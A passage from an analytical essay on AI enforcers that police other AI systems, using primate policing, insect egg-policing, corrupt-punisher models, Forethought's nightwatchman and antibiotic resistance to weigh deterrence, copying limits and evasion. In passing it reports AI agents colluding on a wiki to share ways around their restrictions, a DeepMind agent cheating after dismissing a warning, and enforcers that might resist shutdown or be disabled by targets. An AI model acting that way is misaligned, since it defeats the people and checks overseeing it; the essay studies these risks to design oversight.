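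The method should stay useful longer than the numbers. A company could measure how its payment enforcer and a set of attacking models each improve as their general ability increases, and redesign the task if the attackers improve faster. It could also avoid a chain by starting with an enforcer as capable as the target, though that enforcer might be more capable than the people it protects.

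## What restrains an enforcer stronger than the people it protects?

An AI enforcer strong enough to stop the most capable AI systems could probably also overpower people. People would then need some way other than overpowering it to stop it from abusing its position. Similarly, in some monkey groups, the animals that keep the peace are also the ones best able to hurt the rest.

### Pigtailed macaques

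Pigtailed macaques are monkeys from south-east Asia that live in groups with several adult males and many females. Fights are frequent, and a few powerful animals break them up without taking sides. In *Social Structure, Robustness, and Policing Cost in a Cognitively Sophisticated Species*, Flack, de Waal and Krakauer (2005) studied this in a captive group of 84 at a primate centre in the US state of Georgia. They counted an intervention as policing if a third animal approached a fight, stood between the opponents or threatened both at once. Of 447 interventions, 189 ended or calmed the fight, and only 37 drew an aggressive response. Three males and the top-ranking female accounted for nearly three-quarters of the successes, averaging 34.5 each. These four almost always intervened between animals unrelated to them. Weaker animals that tried to police were less successful and met more retaliation.

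In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) tested what the three males contributed by removing them from the group. On a randomly chosen day every two weeks, for 20 weeks, they confined the males indoors for ten hours, where the males could still see and hear the others. The top-ranking female stayed with the group because removing her might have upset the ranking among the females. Every 15 minutes, an observer recorded which of the remaining animals were grooming each other, playing, sitting in contact or sitting within arm's reach.

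Removing three males from a social network shrinks it automatically, since nobody can groom an absent male. To allow for this, the researchers deleted the three males from the records of ordinary days before comparing them with records from days when the males were absent. The remaining animals had fewer grooming partners (p = 0.009) and fewer play partners (p = 0.027) when the males were away. An animal's neighbours in the network were also more likely to be neighbours of each other, a sign of cliques. According to the article's abstract, all four networks were smaller, but the fall in the number of partners was statistically significant only for grooming and play.

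*Robustness mechanisms in primate societies* (Flack, Krakauer and de Waal, 2005) reports that aggression and biting also increased during the same removals, and that the average rate of reconciliation after fights fell from 25% to 17%. No other animal took over the policing. The absence of a low-ranking female had no comparable effect, and the remaining animals did not seem to be competing for the vacant ranks. Even when the males were present, their policing had stopped or calmed fewer than a fifth of fights, so their presence alone probably prevented many others.

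This is good evidence that the three males mattered in that group, but weaker evidence about macaques in general, because the researchers studied one captive group and removed the same three animals each time. The results also show that relying on so few enforcers makes a group vulnerable.

### Signals that build an enforcer's power

A macaque that expects to lose to another silently bares its teeth, even when the two are at peace. *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism* (Flack, 2017) describes how two animals fight repeatedly until one judges the other much more likely to win and starts giving this signal. Within a pair, the same animal nearly always gives the signal. Once the signaling begins, the two fight less, and the weaker animal spends more time near the stronger one. Flack calls this arrangement a kind of "proto-contract".

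These signals add up to a reputation. According to *A Family of Algorithms for Computing Consensus about Node State*, macaques seem to keep rough track of how many signals they receive and how many animals send them. Flack and colleagues used both to measure an animal's power:

P = T × H, where H = −Σ rⱼ log rⱼ

T is the number of signals the animal receives, and rⱼ is the share of them that comes from animal j. H is larger when more animals signal and when they signal equally often. An animal that receives 40 signals from a single subordinate has H = 0 and therefore no power on this measure. One that receives 4 signals from each of ten subordinates has H ≈ 2.3, using natural logarithms, and scores 40 × 2.3 = 92. Wide agreement matters because a fight may involve several animals, and a policer can stop it easily only if all of them expect to lose to the policer. *Multiple time-scales and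 the developmental dynamics of social systems* points out that this kind of power doesn't simply follow body size or even fighting ability.

The signals help establish an enforcer's power, but they are not quite consent. A subordinate signals because it expects to lose, and these studies don't show subordinates withholding the signal from a policer that treats them badly. The arrangement is limited because it can change. Pairs still fight occasionally after signalling starts, so a subordinate can discover that the other animal has weakened. Adult males also come and go. In the Georgia group, keepers replaced them about every four years, so a bad policer would not have lasted long.

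People could create something similar for AI enforcers by granting their powers for a month at a time and requiring many independent bodies to renew them. As in the macaque measure, a thousand renewals from one company would count for nothing. The renewal would have to control something the enforcer needed, such as network access or the keys that authorise its commands, because otherwise a refusal would have no effect. People could also shut the enforcer down at irregular intervals to confirm that they still can, much as occasional fights keep a macaque's reputation up to date. These tests would be less reassuring with a very capable enforcer, which might accept a temporary shutdown but resist a permanent one. People would therefore have to set up the arrangement before the enforcer was strong enough to refuse it.

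### Enforcers that cheat

Some insect enforcers appear to police for their own benefit. In *"Selfish worker policing" controls reproduction in a Temnothorax ant* (2007), researchers split colonies of *Temnothorax unifasciatus* in two, leaving one half without a queen. Workers in the queenless half fought for rank, and several of the highest-ranking began to lay eggs. When the researchers put eggs from workers and queens into the halves that had a queen, the ants did not selectively remove the workers' eggs. Instead, a few attacks by high-ranking workers seemed to be the main check on reproduction. The attackers may have been improving their own chances of reproducing later.

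The evidence from tree wasps is more direct, though it covers only a few individuals. Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005), in *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, filmed egg-laying in eight colonies for 16 hours each. On average, workers laid about half of the male eggs. Other wasps removed 91% of the workers' eggs within a day of the start of filming, but only 4% of the queens' eggs. When colonies are weighted equally, queens did 49% of the egg-eating and workers 51%, although eight colonies are too few to estimate the split precisely.

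Worker wasps also attacked other workers that were laying eggs, in 54 of 299 laying attempts. In five of those cases the attacker had just laid an egg herself, but the observers generally couldn't tell whether the other attackers were laying too. Wenseleers and colleagues hypothesize that a worker may destroy another's egg to free the cell for her own, which they call "corrupt worker policing". Workers might also police because it makes the colony more efficient or shifts its sex ratio.

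Not all worker policing is selfish in this way. *Specialization in policing behaviour among workers* reports that in the ant *Pachycondyla inversa*, none of the policing workers had active ovaries, so they were not policing to favor their own eggs.

The tree wasps' policing works, whatever their motives. Workers lay half of the male eggs, but only about a tenth of adult males are workers' sons. An enforcer can apparently cheat and still limit cheating by others.

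### When corrupt enforcement sustains cooperation

In 2008, the biologists Omar Eldakar and David Sloan Wilson modelled enforcers that cheat. Individuals in their model either contribute to the common good or selfishly hold back, and either punish selfish members or leave that to others. An altruist that punishes loses something both by contributing and by punishing, while a selfish punisher can offset the loss from punishing with what it gains by not contributing. The population can settle into a stable mix of altruists that never punish and selfish individuals that punish one another. As selfish punishers multiply, each has fewer altruists to exploit and more punishers to contend with, which limits their spread.

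This works only if punishers gain something from punishing. Otherwise, selfish members that left the punishing to others would do even better. For example, a punisher that drives off a rival might get a larger share of what the altruists provide.

In 2011, Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán modeled punishers who may cheat and may also have power, meaning they are harder to punish than everyone else. When punishing leaves the punisher worse off, honest punishers can't sustain cooperation, but cooperation can persist if punishers have power and use it corruptly.

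A simplified illustration with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose each member saves 1 by not contributing, enforcing costs 0.4, and a fraction x of the group are corrupt enforcers. An ordinary cheat expects penalties of 10x, while a corrupt enforcer, being harder to punish, expects only 2x. Corrupt enforcers do exactly as well as honest members who don't enforce when 1 − 0.4 − 2x = 0, which gives x = 0.3. At that point, the payoffs compared with an honest member who doesn't enforce are:

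| Strategy | Saved by cheating | Cost of enforcing | Expected penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, does not enforce | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, enforces | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Ordinary cheat | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Corrupt enforcer | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Seventy percent of members continue to contribute, because ordinary cheating brings no advantage. This result depends on the enforcers' privilege. If enforcers faced the same penalties as everyone else, their share would settle at 6%, ordinary cheats would come out 0.4 ahead, and cheating would spread. With complete immunity, though, a corrupt enforcer would always be 0.6 ahead of an honest member, so corruption would spread until nobody contributed.

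The result is only partly reassuring for people who rely on AI enforcers. Corrupt enforcement can sustain cooperation while most members support a privileged minority, and those members may not think the arrangement is fair. In the illustration, the number of corrupt enforcers stops growing because they penalise one another and because the gains from joining them run out. AI enforcers would limit one another in this way only if they treated abuses by other AI enforcers as cheating. People also couldn't escape the burden by becoming enforcers themselves, whereas members of the model population can.

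### What keeps biological enforcers in check

A honeybee worker who eats eggs can't take over the hive, because she is one weak enforcer among thousands, and the colony loses very little if she eats the wrong ones. But weak enforcers have limits. Among the macaques, policing worked best when a few animals were far more powerful than the rest. In rhesus and long-tailed macaques, whose power seems to be more evenly spread, high-ranking animals that intervene often make fights worse. Flack and colleagues also built a simple model in which the expected harm from fighting first rose as power became more unequal, and fell only once inequality was high. Weak enforcers therefore suit jobs that one individual can do safely, such as eating an egg, but they have to act together to restrain a strong opponent.

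A group of limited AI enforcers could restrain one another if none of them could take a serious step unless most of the group agreed. Suppose each design has a 5% chance of a fault that turns it against people, and that these faults are independent. With five designs, the chance that at least three are faulty is about 0.1%. Five copies of one design would share any fault, so the chance would stay at 5%. Blind spots shared between different designs would also weaken the protection.

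Another restraint on biological enforcers is that they may be policed too. A honeybee worker that eats other workers' eggs will lose her own if she lays any. This restraint often doesn't apply to the strongest member of a group. Tree wasp queens attacked laying workers, but Wenseleers and colleagues never saw workers stop a queen from laying. Like Hendrycks's coalition, mutual policing among AI enforcers would work only if none were stronger than the rest combined. Each enforcer would also need to be able to suspend another. Mutual policing would be much better at catching a single enforcer that abused its power than at preventing collusion among all of them.

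AI enforcers would need to communicate to police one another, and they could use the same channels to collude. Clark describes a case from June 2026 in which AI agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. These agents weren't enforcers, so the case doesn't show that enforcers would collude, but it is a reason for people to provide the channels themselves and read the messages. Clark makes a similar suggestion for AI agents in general.

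Biological enforcers also usually share the fate of the group they police. An immune cell dies with the body, so selection tends to favour immune systems that rarely attack it, although autoimmune disease shows that this restraint can fail. An AI enforcer would share people's fate only while it needed something from them, and its job might gradually end that need. For example, an enforcer that took control of power stations and chip factories to keep harmful AI systems from using them could eventually run them without people.

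An enforcer that depended completely on the people it protects could still exploit them. Suppose it takes a share t of what they produce, and production falls to a fraction 1 − t of its earlier level because they have less reason to work. The enforcer receives t(1 − t) of the earlier output, which is greatest when t is one half. At that rate, production would halve, and people would keep only half of what remained. The enforcer would still stop well short of ruining them, whereas one that didn't need them would lose nothing by doing so.

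### Forethought's nightwatchman

*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the think tank Forethought, describes an extreme case of a powerful enforcer. In its imagined future, probes from Earth settle other star systems. Each probe would carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI system, far more capable than any human. It would enforce a short universal code: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe, and don't create suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise, settlers could govern themselves as they liked. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and property, enforces contracts and does little else.

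The nightwatchman would always be strong enough to defeat any challenge from the settlers. To stay that strong, it would monitor industrial growth and the creation of new AI systems, and require every departing probe to carry a copy of the nightwatchman.

One argument for an enforcer stronger than the people it protects is that the threat of punishment would deter nobody across intergalactic distances. If settlers in one galaxy conquered another, the news might take millions of years to reach the neighbours. Some harms would also leave nobody to respond. If physics allows it, a reckless civilisation might trigger a vacuum collapse that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Forethought also argues that among so many settlements, even a very unlikely disaster becomes almost certain somewhere. If each of ten billion star systems had a one-in-a-billion chance of going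 wrong, about ten of them would. An enforcer that settlers could overthrow would be no use against those most determined to break the code.

The case for an unchallengeable ruler is strongest when harms are both irreversible and able to spread. It is weaker for property disputes, which settlers could often put right later without one.

Forethought acknowledges that the plan could lock in bad rules. A code that was too broad or too hard to amend could block moral and social progress, while one that was too narrow or too easy to amend could let rogue settlers evade or rewrite it. The proposal therefore lets a legitimate authority change the code, perhaps after a vote, but this makes control of the voting extremely valuable. The nightwatchmen might also switch themselves off once the universe's expansion had carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another. The distance would keep a later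 disaster from spreading, but it would do nothing about suffering within a galaxy.

Political bargaining could also put bad rules into the code from the start. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a forum post about a similar system, suggests that the rules might, regrettably, have to permit a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to win China's agreement. An ordinary treaty can contain such a compromise too, but later governments can withdraw from it. This night watchman would also stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence, so there would be no equals that might police it.

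The other danger is that if every nightwatchman had the same design, one bug could affect every settlement at once, and the settlers would be powerless to correct it. Forethought considers using different designs, but each added design increases the chance that at least one is flawed, and a single failure might be enough to destroy everything within reach. If each design had a 5% chance of a fault, a single shared design would have a 5% chance of failing everywhere. With five independent designs ruling separate settlements, the chance that at least one was faulty would be 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

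This trade-off arises because each nightwatchman rules alone. If all five designs shared control of every settlement and acted by majority vote, the chance of a faulty majority would again be about 0.1%. But the designs would have to remain independent for as long as the settlements lasted, and none could be allowed to overpower the others.

Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It expects provably secure AI systems with precise remits to be possible eventually. Such a proof needs an exact statement of what the system must do. Engineers might be able to write that statement for "let no probe leave without a copy", but there is no agreed definition of astronomical suffering. The nightwatchman would have to interpret that part of the code itself, and the settlers would have no way to overrule it.

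## Which biological lessons still hold for AI enforcers?

An AI enforcer is trained rather than evolved, has no kinship with the people it protects, can change within a day, and may be much weaker or stronger than the systems it polices. A lesson from biology can still apply to it if the cause behind the lesson is present despite these differences. Two lessons would be good news for people who rely on AI enforcers: effective policing deters cheating, and limits on reproduction reduce the need for policing. Two others are warnings: imperfect enforcement selects for evasion, and removing cheaters does not stop new ones from appearing.

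### Effective policing deters

If workers eat nearly every egg that other workers lay, laying may stop being worth the effort. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared nine wasp species and the honeybee and found that a smaller share of workers laid eggs in species that killed worker-laid eggs more reliably. The journalist Susan Milius reported that, in colonies with a queen, workers laid more in species where they were more closely related to each other. Kinship alone therefore can't explain why so few workers lay.

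Policing stops in colonies that have lost their queen. About 40% of honeybee workers then lay eggs, according to Ratnieks and Wenseleers, compared with 0.01–0.1% when there is a queen. Among queenless colonies, workers lay less where they are more closely related, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Kinship seems to restrain workers, but less than policing does.

Ten species is a small sample, and losing a queen changes more than the policing, since raising a last batch of sons is then the only way workers can pass on their genes. But the two comparisons have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion.

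Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, calculated when laying stops paying. Imagine a colony of n workers in which one worker starts to lay. The queen lays q male eggs for each one that this worker lays, and a worker's egg is S times as likely to survive as a queen's. The worker's sons then replace a fraction S/q of the queen's sons. Each replacement is worth 0.25 to her, because her relatedness is 0.5 to a son and 0.25 to a brother. But she also stops working, which costs the colony 1/n of its output of brothers (relatedness 0.25) and sisters (relatedness r). Laying pays only if

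0.25 × S/q > (0.25 + r)/n

For the honeybee, Wenseleers and colleagues use 35,000 workers, q = 25 and r = 0.3. The gain from laying is then 0.01S and the loss is about 0.000016, so the gain exceeds the loss only if S is above about 0.0016. If policing kills more than 99.8% of workers' eggs, no worker should lay, a restraint they call "acquiescence". The model predicts that about 56% of honeybee workers would lay if there were no policing. In the European hornet, with about 400 workers, the policing threshold is lower, at 97.7%, mainly because each worker does a larger share of the colony's work.

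In this model, policing that falls slightly short of the threshold deters very little. If policing kills 99% of workers' eggs, the formula still predicts that about 47% of honeybee workers will lay. Wenseleers and colleagues estimate that policing in real honeybees is roughly that effective, yet at most 1 worker in 1,000 has active ovaries. The model gives a good reason for workers not to lay under near-perfect policing, but real workers stop at a lower level of policing than it predicts. Something the model leaves out, such as the queen's influence on workers' ovaries, probably contributes.

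Policing also has to be selective. S compares the survival of workers' eggs with that of the queen's, so if policing destroyed both kinds equally often, S would stay at 1 and laying would be as attractive as before. Stingless bees show the difference:

- In the genus *Melipona*, up to 20% of females become queens even though workers kill nearly all of them, because each has a similar chance of being the one that the colony keeps.
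- *Schwarziana quadripunctata* raises normal queens in large cells, and its workers preferentially kill the dwarf queens that emerge from worker cells. A dwarf queen's chance of heading a colony is 4.6% of a normal queen's. Only 0.6% of females in worker cells become dwarf queens, though their lower fertility may also help to explain this.

An AI enforcer that blocked honest and harmful payments equally often would likewise give no agent a reason to prefer honest ones.

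Deterrence works in bees because policing removes the benefit of cheating and workers' behaviour changes as a result, usually over many generations. No worker has to judge whether she would get away with it. Some animals respond within their own lifetimes, as in certain ants, where a laying worker's ovaries can shrink after nestmates attack her. AI systems' behaviour could change because they anticipate a sanction, because training penalises detected harm, or because operators stop using systems that enforcers keep blocking. The Google DeepMind agent that dismissed the warning against cheating as a bluff seems to have acted on what it expected to happen, but that doesn't show that a real sanction would have deterred it.

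A simple calculation shows how reliable enforcement would have to be. Suppose a harmful act gains the target G if it succeeds and costs it L if the enforcer stops it, which happens with probability p. The act is not worth attempting if

p > G/(G + L)

If a rule-breaker loses as much from a failed attempt as it gains from a successful one, stopping just over half of attempts is enough to make them a net loss on average. If it loses only a hundredth as much, the enforcer has to stop about 99%. Software can often retry with almost no loss, so AI enforcement might have to be nearly as reliable as the bees' policing, or carry a much heavier penalty.

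A penalty also deters only if it matters to the target. Shutting down one copy is no loss to a system indifferent to shutdown, and no penalty deters a system that does harm by mistake. The enforcer may still be able to stop such systems, but it can't expect the threat of a penalty to change what they do. Fining the company that deploys the system may work better, since companies respond to expected losses.

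This lesson holds even if enforcers have no kinship with people, because the target's calculation depends on whether the enforcer acts, not why. But enforcement must stay reliable as both sides change. It can fail to deter a target that is much more capable than the enforcer, because a target that can usually get past the enforcer has little to fear from it.

### Limits on reproduction reduce the need for policing

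In some ants, including fire ants and their relatives (*Solenopsis*), workers have no ovaries and so lay no eggs for nestmates to eat. Wenseleers and colleagues suggest that acquiescence may eventually lead to such sterility, but nobody knows whether the ancestors of these ants policed each other. Honeybee workers raise only about 1 female larva in 10,000 as a queen, so the colony avoids the surplus queens that *Melipona* colonies raise and then kill.

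Many animals set aside the cells that will produce eggs or sperm, called the germ line, early in development. The biologist Leo Buss argued in *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987) that this protects an animal from its own cells. A mutant liver cell may multiply and even kill the animal, but none of its descendants can become an egg or sperm.

Most animals also begin life as a single cell. Suppose that a tenth of an animal's cells carry a mutation that makes them multiply in a way that harms the body. If the animal reproduced by shedding random clumps of 100 cells, 99.997% of the clumps (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰) would contain some mutants, which could then spread inside the offspring. If each offspring instead grew from one randomly chosen cell, 90% would contain no mutants and 10% would contain only mutants. *Multicellularity in animals* explains that bodies made entirely of uncooperative cells do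 worse than other bodies, so selection can remove them. Selfish cell lines therefore rarely outlive the body in which they arise. The Tasmanian devil's tumour is an exception because it passes directly from one body to another.

Biologists disagree about why these arrangements evolved. Denis Roze and Richard Michod modelled how harmful mutations affect whether organisms evolve to start from one cell or from a larger clump, which has a head start in growth. *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles* proposes that shedding a single cell lets a parent stay as large as possible and keep the advantages of size, an explanation that doesn't involve conflict.

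Comparisons between species only partly support the idea that reducing conflict allowed bodies to become more complex. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* reports that organisms that set aside a germ line early in development have more types of cell than others, but not more cells. Organisms that always start from a single cell don't have more cell types or more cells than those that reproduce by splitting.

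According to *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species*, some biologists think that resolving conflict played only a marginal role in the origin of many-celled bodies. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* accepts that the first such bodies had no potential for conflict, because their cells were clones. Conflict became possible as bodies grew larger and their cells accumulated mutations over many divisions.

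AI enforcers need these limits to work now, whatever their origin. A cell line that can't enter the next generation can't spread through a species, and the same should be true of a faulty AI system. The counterpart of the germ line would be a protected master copy that working systems can't alter. Each new system would start from the master, much as an animal starts from one cell. Anything a working copy learned would disappear at the next restart unless people checked it and added it to the master.

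Some of the biologists' proposals for AI resemble this. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose restricting replication and treating variants of a model as genetic material. Rana and Singh want lineage records in which this material would include adapters (add-ons that change how a model behaves), merged models and stored memories. They point to Continual Harness, a recent system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Without a reset, a fault that enters the agent's memory can persist and affect later revisions, like a mutation in a body that reproduces by shedding clumps of cells.

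Restarting from a master copy discards any useful learning that no one has checked yet, such as the description of a new fraud. It also puts any fault in the master into every copy, so a company would do better to maintain several masters and compare them.

Behaviour can also spread without reproduction. The agents at Google DeepMind learned to cheat from a shared library. A limit on copying would need to cover shared notes and tools as well as the models.

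Designers can build in such limits from the start, and the limits don't depend on kinship. Rapid modification is acceptable if people control which changes pass to successors. But the lesson doesn't hold for a model that anyone can download and copy, or for a system capable enough to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control.

### Imperfect enforcement selects for evasion

An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria, which leaves more food and space for any resistant ones. *Recognition–decision–execution*, an article on the design of antimicrobial systems, notes that even doses too low to stop bacteria from growing can favour resistance. Resistant bacteria may pump the drug out, alter the molecule it attacks, repair their membranes better, or slow their metabolism. Insect pests evolve resistance to pesticides in the same way. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026)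 observes that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

Selection of this kind can be very fast. Suppose that 1 target in 10,000 can always evade an enforcer, that the enforcer removes 90% of the others in each round, and that the survivors copy themselves at equal rates. The ratio of evaders to others rises tenfold each round, so evaders make up half of the population after 4 rounds and 99% after 6. If the enforcer removed only half of the others per round, evaders would take about 14 rounds to reach half of the population. Stricter enforcement therefore makes evaders spread faster unless it stops them too.

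A smaller population is also less likely to contain evaders. Among a million targets, about 100 would be evaders at the start. Among 1,000, there is about a 10% chance that any would be, so an enforcer might eliminate the whole population before an evader appeared. Limits on copying therefore slow the evolution of evasion and reduce the amount of policing needed.

Individuals can evade enforcement by avoiding the enforcer or attacking it. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe how workers of two Asian honeybees, *Apis florea* and *Apis cerana*, lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen, who would otherwise eat their eggs. An AI system could similarly move to a company without enforcers, or disable the enforcer watching it. Making the enforcer better at recognising harm would not prevent either of these.

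None of this requires an intelligent target. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. Müller and his colleagues use the same reasoning to call for complete human control of AI reproduction.

Selection favors evading imperfect enforcement, but such enforcement doesn't always collapse. In honeybees, roughly 1 in 100 worker-laid eggs escapes policing, yet anarchistic colonies remain rare. Evasion may stay uncommon because it harms the colony in which it arises, and that colony has to compete with others. AI systems that evaded enforcement would face no such penalty unless people imposed one.

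The argument also depends on evaders leaving more successors than other targets, and on those successors inheriting the means of evasion. If a company deletes every agent at the end of its task and starts the next one from an unchanged master copy, an agent that evades the enforcer leaves no successors to inherit its method. Most cancers have the same limit. Tumour cells can evolve to escape a patient's immune system, but they die with the patient, so the next patient's tumour has to evolve its own means of escape.

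Deleting agents is not enough if developers use the enforcer's alarms to decide which versions to keep, because discarding every version that sets off an alarm still leaves those whose harm the enforcer can't detect. As a precaution, developers could use a second enforcer, whose findings never influence training, to check for harm the first has missed.

A single agent might also learn to evade an enforcer by trying repeatedly and adjusting its behaviour. This learning doesn't depend on selection, so it can happen even if the agent leaves no successors. Frequent restarts would limit it, unless the agent could save what it had learned somewhere that later agents could read.

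To slow resistance, doctors can sometimes give drugs in an order where the change that protects bacteria from one drug makes them more vulnerable to the next. According to *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, researchers have used measured and artificial data to calculate which orders should work best. An AI version might alternate between enforcers that look for different signs. An agent that split a theft into hundreds of small payments would get past a check on the size of payments, but would be easier to catch with a check on their number. Alternating would help only where evading one enforcer made the target more visible to another. Switching enforcers on and off is less promising, because according to *Recognition–decision–execution*, intermittent treatment changes the form of the selection on bacteria without reducing its total strength.

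Selection for evasion doesn't depend on kinship. Rapid modification speeds it up by providing more variants, and a capability gap makes successful evaders more likely. People can prevent it by design, but only if evading the enforcer never helps a system get copied.

### Removal cannot keep up with continuing production

In 1988, the ecologist Ronald Pulliam described how animals can persist in places where they can't replace themselves. In a *source* habitat, births exceed deaths and the surplus animals move elsewhere. In a *sink* habitat, deaths exceed births, so the population would disappear without newcomers. But as long as animals keep moving in from the source, the sink can stay full, and may even contain most of the species' members. Removing animals from the sink does not stop more from arriving.

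Harmful AI systems could be in a similar position. Suppose that 1,000 permitted systems grow in number by 10% each generation, and that in each generation faulty updates, theft or misuse create new harmful systems equal to 1% of the permitted ones. The harmful systems don't copy themselves, and enforcers remove half of the existing ones each generation. If Nₜ is the number of permitted systems and Hₜ the number of harmful ones, then

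Hₜ₊₁ = 0.5Hₜ + 0.01Nₜ

Starting from none, there are 10 harmful systems after one generation and 16 after two. After 50 generations, there are about 117,400 permitted systems and 1,960 harmful ones, although enforcers have been removing half of them all along. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Harmful systems after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| None | about 1,960 |
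| Enforcers remove 90% of existing harmful systems each generation | about 1,170 |
| Enforcers remove all existing harmful systems each generation | about 1,070 |
| New harmful systems fall from 1% to 0.5% of permitted ones | about 980 |
| The number of permitted systems stays at 1,000 | 20 |

Halving the production of harmful systems does more than removing every existing one each generation, because a new batch of more than 1,000 still appears after each removal. The figures are invented, and the result would differ if enforcers could catch harmful systems as soon as they appeared. Enforcers don't lose control completely in this example, because although the number of harmful systems keeps rising, it levels off relative to the number of permitted ones, at about 1.7%. That ratio may be tolerable if each harmful system does only a little damage, but not if a single one could cause a disaster.

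If harmful systems can copy themselves faster than enforcers remove them, their number grows even without new arrivals. Limits on copying keep the harmful population dependent on new arrivals.

Animal bodies have a similar problem, because killing tumour cells doesn't prevent the next mutation. But damaged cells can destroy themselves, which stops some tumours before they start.

Enforcement can reduce the number of new cheaters if it affects whatever is producing them. An AI enforcer that traced each harmful system to a particular update, stolen file or careless customer would help people fix the cause, and lineage records would make the tracing easier. Penalties could also deter the companies responsible from letting more harmful systems arise, even when the threat of shutdown does not deter the AI systems themselves.

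The arithmetic doesn't depend on genes, so it applies to AI systems as well as to animals. Because AI systems are designed, developers can make the problem easier by improving their tests or releasing fewer systems, while an animal can't decide to have fewer mutations. Rapid modification makes the problem harder because every change to a permitted system is another chance to produce a harmful one. A capability gap makes removal less effective.

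### The four lessons compared

Biology offers two reassuring lessons, about deterrence and limits on copying, and two warnings, about evasion and continuing production. The warnings hold up better for AI enforcers, mainly because a capability gap can defeat deterrence and limits on copying but makes the other two problems worse.

| Lesson | AI systems are designed | Enforcers have no kinship with people | Systems change quickly | Capability gaps may be large |
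|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective policing deters | **Conditional:** targets, or the companies behind them, must respond to expected losses | **Holds:** the target's risk doesn't depend on the enforcer's motive | **Conditional:** enforcement must stay reliable as both sides change | **Fails** if the target can usually evade the enforcer |
| Limits on reproduction reduce the need for policing | **Holds:** developers can build the limits in | **Holds:** the limits work without shared genes | **Conditional:** people must control which changes pass to successors | **Fails** if a system can copy itself without permission |
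| Imperfect enforcement selects for evasion | **Conditional:** evaders must leave more successors, which inherit the means of evasion | **Holds:** kinship plays no part | **Holds,** and evasion can spread faster | **Holds,** and evaders are more likely to appear |
| Removal cannot keep up with continuing production | **Conditional:** developers may be able to cut production at the source | **Holds:** kinship plays no part | **Holds,** and each change is a new chance of harm | **Holds,** and removal becomes harder |
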